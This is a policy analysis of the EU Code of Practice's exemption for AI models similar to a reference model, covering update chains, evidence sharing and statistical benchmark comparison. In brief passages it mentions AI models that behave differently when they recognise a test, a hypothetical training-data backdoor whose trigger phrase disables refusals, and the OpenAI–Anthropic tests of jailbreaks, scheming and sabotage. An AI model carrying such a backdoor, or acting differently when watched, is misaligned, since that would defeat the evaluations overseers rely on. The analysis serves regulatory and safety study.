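OpenAI may soon change these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold.

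Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

Anthropic can release a modest update without a new risk analysis, and the update may be in use for months before the next Risk Report covers it. That report must include evidence about every model, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and explain why it grouped them. A weak similarity claim would therefore stand until the next report, when Anthropic would have to justify it publicly. The Code requires no such later justification for a model that passes on every risk, because its developer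 is exempt from the six-monthly updates.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with European and Californian law, already includes that exemption. It lists two reasons not to update a Model Report after six months: the model is "similarly safe or safer", or its capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code is stricter on the second reason, because it requires that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that had become more inclined to deceive its users, or had gained access to new tools, might not need an updated report.

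OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. These evaluations could catch an incorrect similarity claim, but the framework doesn't require them for every update.

### How small steps add up

Companies release updates in long series, and each model is usually a little better than the last. Suppose outside evaluators tested the original model in the virology example, which scored 45%. The developer then releases five successors, and each scores 2 points more than the one before:

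45% → 47% → 49% → 51% → 53% → 55%

Each time, the developer compares the new model with its immediate predecessor and calls them equal. It might treat the 2-point gain as measurement error, or rely on the Code's allowance for minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. On the 107 virology questions that need no images, 2 points is about two more correct answers, and few people would call in outside evaluators over that. But the fifth successor scores 10 points above the original, which is about 11 more correct answers. The developer never compared those two models directly, and no outsider has tested any of the five successors.

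In general, if the developer ignores an increase of up to d points at each step, then after n steps the score can be as high as

b(original) + n × d

If it compares every new model with the original instead, the limit stays at b(original) + d however many models it releases.

Safeguards and tools can drift as well as scores. A developer might loosen a filter slightly in one release and add a tool in the next, and each change could look harmless compared with the previous model. By the fifth successor, the outside evaluation may also be several years old, and evaluators may have since found much better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

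Whether the Code allows such chains depends on how one reads the requirement that a newer reference model has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". On a permissive reading, each successor meets it. Its developer evaluated it in-house, decided that its risk was acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The model had no outside evaluation, but the rule that requires one also contains the exemption, so a developer that used the exemption properly still completed the full process. Appendix 2.1 does not expressly exclude a reference model that itself relied on another model.

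The stricter reading relies on a passage at the end of Appendix 2.2. If a reference model loses its status and the developer can't find another, the developer must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the model that depended on it. This wording implies that a model with an exemption has skipped parts of the full process. If so, it hasn't completed that process and can't be a reference for the next model. In the example, the developer could use the original as the reference for the 47% model, but could not use the 47% model as the reference for the 49% one.

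The stricter reading is more convincing because it gives the word "full" a purpose and fits Samwald and colleagues' instruction to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Letting a company go from 45% to 55% without new outside testing would serve that aim badly. But the permissive reading is plausible enough that a company could adopt it in good faith, and the AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance.

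Even on the permissive reading, a chain has some limits. The developer still has to evaluate each model in-house and compare it with the risk levels in its own safety framework, which don't change when a new model comes out. The condition about other grounds for doubt also becomes harder to meet, because by the time the developer uses the 53% model as a reference, it knows that model scored 8 points above the last one outsiders tested.

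These checks are weakest when the original model qualified only because of its age. If it was on the market before July 2025 and no outsider ever tested it, a company could, on the permissive reading, release all six models without any outside evaluation.

The companies' own rules limit chains to different degrees. For its trigger, Anthropic compares a new model with every model it has already analysed publicly, so the baseline can rise a little with each release, although the regular Risk Reports limit how long this can continue. OpenAI's danger thresholds are fixed, so a long enough chain should eventually cross one, but someone has to test the models well enough to notice. Google DeepMind limits chains most directly, by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. A developer that applied the same rule to outside testing would compare its 49% model with the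 original, find a gap of 4 points rather than the 2 in the previous comparison, and have good reason to ask the outside group to test again.

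## Getting safety evidence about another developer's model

A developer that uses its own earlier model as the reference already has test results, user logs and the staff who did the work. To use another company's model, it has to collect evidence from public documents, its own tests, or a competitor that may not want to help. How much it can collect depends mostly on whether it can download the model.

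| Evidence | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Anyone can download them | The developer keeps them |
| Architecture | Visible in the files needed to run the model | Usually a general description at most |
| Training data | Usually a summary at most | Usually a summary at most |
| Version without safeguards | An outsider can make one by retraining the model | Only for evaluators the developer chooses |
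| Evaluation results | Published scores, plus any test the outsider runs | Published scores, plus tests through the public interface |
| Raw transcripts | From the outsider's own tests | From the outsider's own tests, with the developer's filters on |
| Incident records | News reports and public databases | News reports and public databases |

Training data is nearly as hard to examine for an open-weight model as for a proprietary one, because evaluators can't tell from the parameters what the developer trained them on. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many models old enough to qualify as references without a Model Report may have no summary until the August 2027 deadline.

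A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. It shows whether the model scored low because it couldn't do the task, refused to, or had a broken tool. Under the Code, a Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more, but a competitor has no right to see any of these samples.

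Incident records are the hardest to get. When a model contributes to serious harm, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires its developer to send the AI Office an analysis of the cause, including what the user typed and which safeguards failed, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. For an open-weight model, a complete record may not exist, since the developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

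### Why downloading the model isn't enough

Suppose a start-up wants to use Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, as its reference for biology. Meta reported training it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold. The start-up can download Llama, train it not to refuse, and test both models on the same virology questions with the same prompts and tools, which would be a fairer comparison than any published score could give.

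But the parameters alone don't meet the Code's presumption of visibility, because a full risk assessment also draws on how people use the model, what has gone wrong with it and, where relevant, whether anyone tampered with the training data.

Testing can't fill all of these gaps. Someone may have planted examples in the training data that make the model stop refusing harmful requests whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to type it.

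The virology questions may also have leaked into the reference model's training data. If it memorised some answers, its score of 45% would overstate its ability. A new model that scored 45% without having seen the questions would then be more capable, but it would still pass the comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

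The start-up can still argue that it knows enough. It could write new virology questions, which can't have been in the training data of a model from 2024, and search for reported incidents. This argument would be reasonable for an old and widely studied model but weaker for an obscure one, because a lack of reported problems may only mean that few people have looked.

### What a published score leaves out

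With a proprietary model, an outsider often has to start from a number in the developer's own documents. That number means little without the method. Suppose a competitor reports that its model got 45% on the virology test, and the start-up's model gets 42%. The start-up seems to pass. But the competitor gave its model a web browser and counted the best of five attempts, while the start-up allowed one attempt and no browser. Under the start-up's conditions, the competitor's model would have got 35%:

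| Comparison | Reference model | New model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published score against own test | 45% | 42% | Appears to pass |
| Both models under the same conditions | 35% | 42% | Fails |

Errors that inflate the reference model's score make it easier to claim similarity, and the company making the claim has little incentive to look for them. Errors that lower the score are less dangerous because they make the comparison harder to pass. For example, if the start-up tests the competitor's model through its public interface, filters may block some questions and reduce the score.

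To interpret a score, an outsider needs to know at least the model version, the set of questions, the number of attempts, the tools, and how the testers counted refusals. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. They found that companies usually report capability and risk tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

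### Where the evidence circulates

The usual public source of safety evidence is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a new model. It gives test scores, describes safeguards and often summarises what outside testers found. The developer controls what goes into it. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight companies lists nine outside groups that tested GPT-5, including METR and British and American government institutes. OpenAI agreed on excerpts with the testers but had the final say over what its system card included.

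Testers' own reports can be more informative, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. Companies set different terms for outside testers. Anthropic could review and possibly redact their findings before publication, whereas the Chinese developer Z.ai let its testers publish without approval once the model was released. Google DeepMind did not name its testers. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

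The Model Report would be far more useful to a competitor than a system card. It contains all the relevant evaluation results and describes how the evaluators ran and scored each test and what they did to draw out the model's abilities. But only the AI Office receives it in full.

Article 53 of the AI Act entitles companies that build products on someone else's model to some documentation, including the model's architecture and size, its intended tasks, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation doesn't have to include safety results. A start-up that became a competitor's customer might learn how the competitor's model differs in design from its own, but not how well that model answers virology questions without its filters.

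The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a more private channel. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but most small developers don't belong. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One member might warn the others about a trick that defeats several companies' filters. Such a warning could give a company reason to doubt a reference model, but it contains far less than the full record the company would need to rely on one.

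Government institutes publish some of their tests. In late 2024, the British and American institutes released joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, and the American institute has since published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. These reports are valuable because the institutes don't sell models and can run the same tests on several of them. However, the institutes decide which models to cover, and they may leave out details that would help an attacker.

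Two companies can also agree to exchange information about risk. Samwald and colleagues expect some signatories to sign such agreements, and encourage signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. A start-up can ask a competitor for an agreement, but the competitor can refuse.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's half. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some filters that would have interfered with the tests.

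OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Following the right instructions.** The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety training less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- **False statements.** The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers.
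- **Scheming.** In tests of whether a model would deceive people or work against them, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

Anthropic's half of the tests covered behaviors such as sabotage, flattery and help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

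OpenAI warned that its results were not a like-for-like comparison, and a reader couldn't have learned why from the scores alone. For the tests of conflicting instructions, people had found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same conversations to the others. This probably made Claude look better, because the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. In one set of jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. Settings also affected the scores, as Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with its reasoning turned on.

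The exercise shows that competitors can test each other's models without sharing the parameters. It would not have been enough to support a similarity claim about biology or cyber-attacks, because it mainly tested how the models tend to behave rather than what they can do, and because neither company had to reveal its training data or incident records. Both companies also brought strong models and large safety teams to the exchange, and a start-up with one model and no such team would have much less to offer.

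### Why companies hold evidence back

Security is the best reason for withholding access to a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, some for less than $50 a run. A leaked copy without safeguards could do enormous damage, so Anthropic can't reasonably give one to every start-up that asks. But a start-up can compare scores without a copy, because an evaluator could run the tests on Anthropic's own hardware and pass on only the results and the method.

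Transcripts can also be hazardous, since a good answer to a virology question may help an attacker. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, because later models may train on them. Developers could withhold the questions and answers but still publish the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rules. Those details would have been enough to show that the comparison between 45% and 42% was unfair.

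Developers have a fairly strong case for treating architecture and training data as trade secrets, because competitors could copy them. The case is weaker for test methods, because a signatory already has to describe them to the AI Office and publishing most of that description would take little extra work. The exception is a new technique for drawing out a model's abilities, which may be commercially valuable or help people misuse the model.

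Competition law is a more difficult obstacle. It limits the sensitive commercial information that competitors can exchange, such as prices and future plans. A Model Report must describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, so two companies that swapped complete reports could get into legal trouble. Old test results for a model already on sale are much less sensitive, and an independent body could collect them and remove anything about future products.

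Companies also have a commercial reason not to share safety evidence, though they are less likely to mention it. If a company pays for a month of outside testing and shares everything it learns, a competitor might use the results to avoid paying for its own testing. Charging for the evidence would reduce this problem, as would exchanging results of similar value, which OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### How much companies disclose

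The 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 items, from training data to how they enforce their rules for users. The average score was about 41. The index covered each company's main model as of May 2025, so it included many models that are now old enough to serve as references, such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Open-weight developers scored higher on average than proprietary ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. These figures imply averages of about 50 for the five open-weight developers and about 35 for the eight proprietary ones.

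IBM scored 95. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), it was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and it gave auditors and other outsiders access to the data. But the best-documented models may be the least useful as references. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations for training, about a seventeenth of the AI Act's threshold. Even if the Code allowed a reference model that small, a much larger new model would probably outscore it.

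The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of this fall is probably due to tougher questions, since 55 of the 100 items were new. But some companies also became more secretive. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, which help little in comparing two models' risks.

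The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and two of the six areas bear on what an outsider can learn:

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
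| xAI | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

The three leaders mainly sell proprietary models. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have all released important open-weight models, and none got better than a D+ in either area. The grades apply to whole companies, some of which release both open-weight and proprietary models, and "information sharing" covers lobbying and public statements as well as technical documents. Even so, both indices suggest that an outsider who picks a well-known open-weight model will have to do most of the safety testing alone.

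Because Mistral has signed the Code, its newer models can become formally eligible as references, even though the company tied for the lowest grades in both areas.

### Regulators can wait months too

Public authorities have more influence than a start-up, but they don't always get access quickly. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had promised ENISA access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and a newer version, 5.1, remained closed to the agency for the time being.

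ENISA got access more easily from OpenAI, which had already provided its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and it negotiated access to Mythos 5. The European Commission has been able to demand access to models since August, so it may not have to wait as long. A private company has neither that power nor the EU's bargaining position.

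### What the Code offers smaller developers

The Code makes some allowances for small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits. These companies can:

- write a less detailed Model Report, as far as their size requires
- put one board member in charge of overseeing risk, where a larger company would need a committee
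- have the board review risk management from time to time, without an internal audit department
- ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations before release and with evaluators' access afterwards

The Code also allows small companies to be exempted from some reporting duties. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" but doesn't have to, and the Code doesn't specify whether this means money, computing time or just advice. The Code doesn't relax the similarity test for small companies, so one with 30 staff needs to know as much about its reference model as OpenAI would.

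Many small developers adapt someone else's open-weight model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a model developer's duties only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A small developer can afford the benchmark comparison. Suppose it asks each of two models the 107 text-only virology questions ten times, and each answer costs 5 cents:

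2 × 107 × 10 × €0.05 = €107

It would also need the questions, which their makers don't publish. Running a very large open-weight model takes a server with about eight high-end chips. Renting one for a week would cost about €5,000, assuming a rate of €30 an hour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a free, open-source tool in which AI agents build test situations for another model, so a small team can look for bad behaviour without inventing every scenario itself.

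Most start-ups cannot afford specialist work such as a laboratory trial with 153 novices or a permanent team of experts in biology, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control. Small developers can therefore produce the scores for a similarity claim quite cheaply, but not the deeper evidence about the reference model that would make those scores meaningful.

### Does the exemption favour large companies?

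A newcomer has no past models to cite, and outside testing takes a bigger share of its budget. If outside evaluations for all four risks cost €1 million, that is 5% of the annual budget of a company that spends €20 million a year, but 0.005% for one that spends €20 billion. The larger company is also more likely to qualify for the exemption. If it does, it can release a modest update without waiting for outside testers, while the newcomer has to find testers and give them a month.

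Part of this difference is justified. Nobody outside the newcomer has tested its models, so an outside evaluation is likely to reveal more than another evaluation of a familiar model would. The disadvantage also shrinks once the newcomer has taken its first model through the full process, because it can then use that model as a reference for the next.

The complaint is much stronger against the clause for models from before July 2025, because a company that started early enough may never have paid the entry cost that newcomers must pay.

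The AI Office receives the Model Reports, so it could ask signatories for permission to publish a standard set of scores for accepted models, along with the test conditions. A newcomer would then know how the scores were produced and could run the same tests on its own model, but it would still lack the parameters, incident records and other information on which the Code bases its presumption of visibility.

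A government institute or an independent company could act as a shared evaluator. It could test the newcomer's model and a competitor's under the same conditions, examine both companies' confidential records, and report only whether the new model seemed riskier. The competitor would have to consent, and the AI Office would have to accept the evaluator's knowledge in place of the newcomer's, because the Code requires the signatory itself to know enough about the reference model. The newcomer would still pay for outside testing, but a side-by-side comparison should take less time than a full evaluation of an unfamiliar model.

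## Running the benchmarks and comparing the scores

Once a developer can run both models, it has to check that the new model doesn't score higher than the reference model on any benchmark. The Code's score rule allows exceptions only for a "negligible margin of error" and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Samwald and colleagues require benchmarks that are lightweight, relevant to the risk and at least state of the art.

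The rule doesn't name any benchmarks, set a minimum number of them or specify a numerical margin. The developer chooses all three, and those choices largely determine whether its model passes.

### Which benchmarks count

A virology test is clearly relevant to biological risk, but it is less clear whether the developer must also test chemistry, laboratory protocols or DNA sequence design. A new model may have improved at only one of these. Some risks may have no established test. Vanschoren described safety benchmarks for the Code's risk categories as still in development.

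The Code refers to "benchmarks" in the plural, so one probably isn't enough, but two might be. Although the benchmarks are light-weight, the developer has to run them to the same standard as its main evaluations, with reproducible results and state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what the model can do.

### How large a gap is negligible

The comparison needs a margin for error. If two models are equally able, chance decides which scores higher on a given benchmark, so the new one comes out ahead about half the time. With five independent benchmarks, it would score higher on at least one about 31 times in 32.

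The Code has two kinds of margin, which work in opposite directions. The "negligible margin of error" and the allowance for minor gains help the developer. Samwald and colleagues also require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error, which makes the claim harder to support. Without this safety margin, a careless test would be easier to pass than a careful one, because almost any gap in scores is within the measurement error of a 20-question test.

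These provisions fit together if the developer first sets the largest gain that would be too small to matter, and then shows that the true gain is smaller than that, even after allowing for error. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. In a drug trial, it shows that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. In a similarity claim, "worse" means more capable of something dangerous. This is the right test to use, although the Code doesn't mention it by name.

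### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the new model scores 62% and the reference model 60%, each on its own random sample of 200 questions. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in the gap between them:

SE = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

An ordinary significance test would need a gap of nearly 10 points before it counted the difference as real. The developer can therefore truthfully report "no significant difference", but the test was too small to find anything except a large one. To see how much better the new model might be, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the gap:

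2 + 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ 10 points

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. A limit calculated this way falls below the true gap in only about one test in 20. So the new model could well be 10 points better than the reference model, even though the developer found no significant difference.

In the virology example, both models score 45% on the 107 questions that need no images. The same calculation gives a standard error of 6.8 points for the difference between them, so the new model could be up to about 11 points better. If it really were 10 points better, an ordinary significance test would fail to detect the difference about seven times in ten.

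Developers often claim that models perform equally well without running the right test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, such as a quantized one, performs about as well as the original. None of these claims was based on a margin set in advance.

### Running a non-inferiority test

The test itself is simple:

1. Before running either model, write down the margin m, the largest gain that would not matter.
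2. Run both models, preferably on the same questions.
3. Calculate the upper limit of the gap.
4. Pass the new model only if the upper limit is below m.

With a 2-point margin, the model that scored 62% fails because its upper limit is 10 points. A model that matched the reference model's 60% would also fail, with an upper limit of 8 points. On 200 questions, the new model would have to score below 54% to pass.

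A larger test makes it easier for a model to pass if it deserves to. Suppose both models would get a share p of all such questions right, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing (the test's "power"). The number of questions it needs for each model is

n = 2p(1 − p) × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, and the 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. With p at 60% and a 2-point margin, each model needs about 7,400 questions.

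The developer needs fewer if both models answer the same questions, because it no longer has to worry that one of them got an easier set. What matters then is the share d of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

If the models disagree on 20% of questions (d = 20%), about 3,100 questions are enough. Singh used this formula for compressed models and found that the number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. For a 2-point margin, a typical comparison needed 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 on GPQA, a harder science test. Two separately trained models probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would require more questions.

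Both formulas assume the models are equally able. If the new model is really 1 point better, which is still within the 2-point margin, the developer needs about 12,400 shared questions for the same chance of passing. If it is 5 points weaker, about 250 are enough. The rule is therefore easiest to use for models clearly weaker than the reference, and hardest to use for the near-identical updates that developers might most want to exempt.

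If a developer asks 107 questions ten times each, the 1,070 answers reduce the error from a model's answers varying between runs. But the 107 questions may still happen to suit one model better than the other, and reducing that risk requires a larger set of questions.

At 5 cents an answer, running 3,100 questions on two models would cost only €310. The greater expense is paying virologists to write and check that many good questions.

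### Equal scores, different answers

Comparing the models question by question also shows changes that don't appear in the total scores. In Singh's data, 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original gave identical scores. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right.

If a new model and the model it is compared with each answer 48 of the 107 virology questions correctly, the new one might have gained ten answers and lost ten others. This would matter a great deal if all ten gains concerned a step that novices usually fail. The scores would still satisfy the Code's rule, but the developer would have reason to think the risk had risen. The developer should have an expert read the questions that only the new model got right.

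### The temptation to use wide margins and few benchmarks

The Code requires the new model to pass on every benchmark. If the developer runs five independent ones, each with 80% power, an equally safe model passes them all only about a third of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The developer would need about 5,600 shared questions on each benchmark, instead of 3,100, to restore an 80% chance of passing all five. Scores on benchmarks for the same risk tend to rise and fall together, so the chance of passing all five with 3,100 questions each would be somewhat better than a third. Even so, a developer could greatly improve its chance of passing by dropping four of the benchmarks, without making its model any safer.

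It could instead pool all the questions into one test. This would give a more precise result, but a loss in chemistry could cancel out a gain in virology, and the Code's requirement that "all" scores pass seems to rule out pooling.

Widening the margin saves even more work. For two equally able models that would both score about 60%, the developer needs roughly this many questions for 80% power:

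| Margin | Different questions for each model | Same questions, models disagree on 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 29,700 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 500 |
| 10 points | 300 | 125 |

The 107 virology questions are too few to support even a 10-point margin, so a developer that relies on them alone must either accept a margin of about 11 points or run a test that an equally able model will often fail.

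*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether each model did equally well in both languages, within a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed, although four of them showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A margin this wide may be fine for puzzles, but a 10-point gain is a lot to disregard on questions that bear on dangerous work.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which evaluates models that make automated decisions, defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and recommends a smaller one when mistakes have serious consequences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, favors basing the margin on a practical requirement over picking a round number. For a similarity claim, the margin should depend on how much a few extra points would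 help an attacker. Nobody knows this precisely, and scores may track real danger poorly. A developer therefore has no firm basis for any particular margin, which is a reason to choose a small one and explain the choice.

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results is worse than having few benchmarks. If the new model is better than the reference by exactly the margin, it should fail, but it has a 5% chance of passing each test by mistake. If a developer runs ten independent tests, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least one, and the developer could report only that one.

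A developer can avoid suspicion by fixing its margin, benchmarks and method in a dated document before it runs either model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU for outside evaluators, recommends this kind of advance commitment. The Code doesn't require it for benchmark comparisons. However, a Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding the risk, so the AI Office should be able to see any benchmark the developer ran and then left out of its claim.

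### Giving both models a fair test

Statistical methods account only for chance. If the developer tests the two models under different conditions, adding more questions makes the comparison more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The two models need the same tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring, and the testers need to put equal effort into both.

These settings can change a score by far more than a 2-point margin. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They varied how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each model could use on a task. They also let the models submit more than one answer and counted a task as solved if any answer was right, except on HealthBench, where answers could earn partial credit.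 In a small test on one model, Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the model's output.

| What changed | Benchmark | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget from 64,000 to 5 million | Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 12 points |
| Token budget from 1 million to 10 million | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 points |
| Token budget from 16,000 to 10 million | HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 points |
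| Several answers instead of one | Humanity's Last Exam | 17 points |
| Several answers instead of one | FrontierMath | 6 points |
| Answer filter, with identical model output | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33 points |

The first five rows are averages from McFadyen and colleagues, and individual models varied widely around them. Their study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. In about half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which real users often can't provide. Even so, a developer could easily turn a fail into a pass by giving the reference model a bigger budget than the new one.

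### Why equal settings can still mislead

Both models need a large token budget as well as an equal one, because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 at the frontier.

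Suppose the old and new models each solve half the tasks in a cyber benchmark with 2.5 million tokens, but with 50 million the old one solves 60% and the new one 75%. A developer that tested only at the smaller budget would report a tie. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched token budgets over a wide range. To support a similarity claim, the new model should also pass the comparison at the largest budget that a realistic attacker would pay for.

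A high token limit is hard to combine with a lightweight benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model on the whole set could therefore take up to 17.75 billion tokens. A developer could start with a low limit and stop there if the new model fails, but it would need to run the tasks at the high limit before it could claim a pass.

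Prompts can also distort the comparison, because a prompt that staff spent months refining for last year's model may work badly on this year's. The International Network advises evaluators to always score answers the same way, but to adapt prompts to each model when measuring its capabilities. A similarity claim is about what people could get out of each model by misusing it, so testers should look for the best prompt for each and spend about the same time on both.

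The developer should also refine its prompts on different questions from those it uses for the final score, or the prompts may work only on that test. The Network suggests, as a starting point, reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final score. That would be only about 27 of the 107 virology questions, so it would be better to refine the prompts on virology questions from elsewhere.

The Network warns that a model can also look less capable because of a wrong setting or because the tested version is a cheaper, compressed copy. If this happens to the new model, it may pass by mistake. The developer can catch such faults by reading some of the failed answers. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their scores may not reflect how they would perform in real use.

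The developer should rerun the benchmarks on the reference model instead of reusing last year's score, because testing methods improve. Suppose the old model scored 45% last year but scores 60% with this year's methods, and the new model scores 58%. The new model looks safer than the old one, but the developer accepted the old model's risk based on its 45% score. The developer has to reconsider that judgement before it can use the old model as a reference.

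### Leaked questions

If only the reference model has trained on the benchmark's questions, the new model may pass when it shouldn't, as in the Llama example. If only the new model has trained on them, its score is too high and it may fail when it should pass. If both have memorised the answers, they may tie with high scores, whatever their real abilities.

A developer can check for leaked questions by having experts write new ones of about the same difficulty. Suppose the reference model gets 45% on the old questions and 35% on the new ones, while the new model gets 44% and 43%. The reference model was probably trained on some of the old questions, and the new model is the more capable of the two, although it seemed slightly weaker at first.

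Keeping questions private helps prevent leaks, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good. The American standards agency NIST (2026) has set up a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment.

Answers can also leak during the test if a model with a web browser finds them online. Blocking sites that carry the questions and searching the transcripts for cheating is a better solution than turning off the browser, which would make the model less capable than it is when an attacker uses it.

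### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that one model got every question right on an official American law school admission test, while the other leading models scored 92–99%. Two models that both get 99% on such a test may differ greatly on harder work.

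Scores on tests of dangerous skills have also approached the maximum. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber test suites, where the longest task takes a person 12 hours. If one model could manage a 15-hour task and another a 60-hour one, both would score close to 100% and appear similar.

Statistical tests don't catch this problem and can make the tie look like strong evidence. Scores near 100% vary little, so the standard error is small and the upper limit may be well below the margin. A benchmark that is much too hard has the same problem, because two models that both score 1% also tie.

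The requirement that benchmarks be at least state-of-the-art should exclude saturated ones, although the Code doesn't say so directly. A sensible developer would use only benchmarks on which the reference model scores well above chance and well below the maximum. As models improve, the developer would have to replace these benchmarks and run the reference model on the new ones.

### Comparing scores across developers

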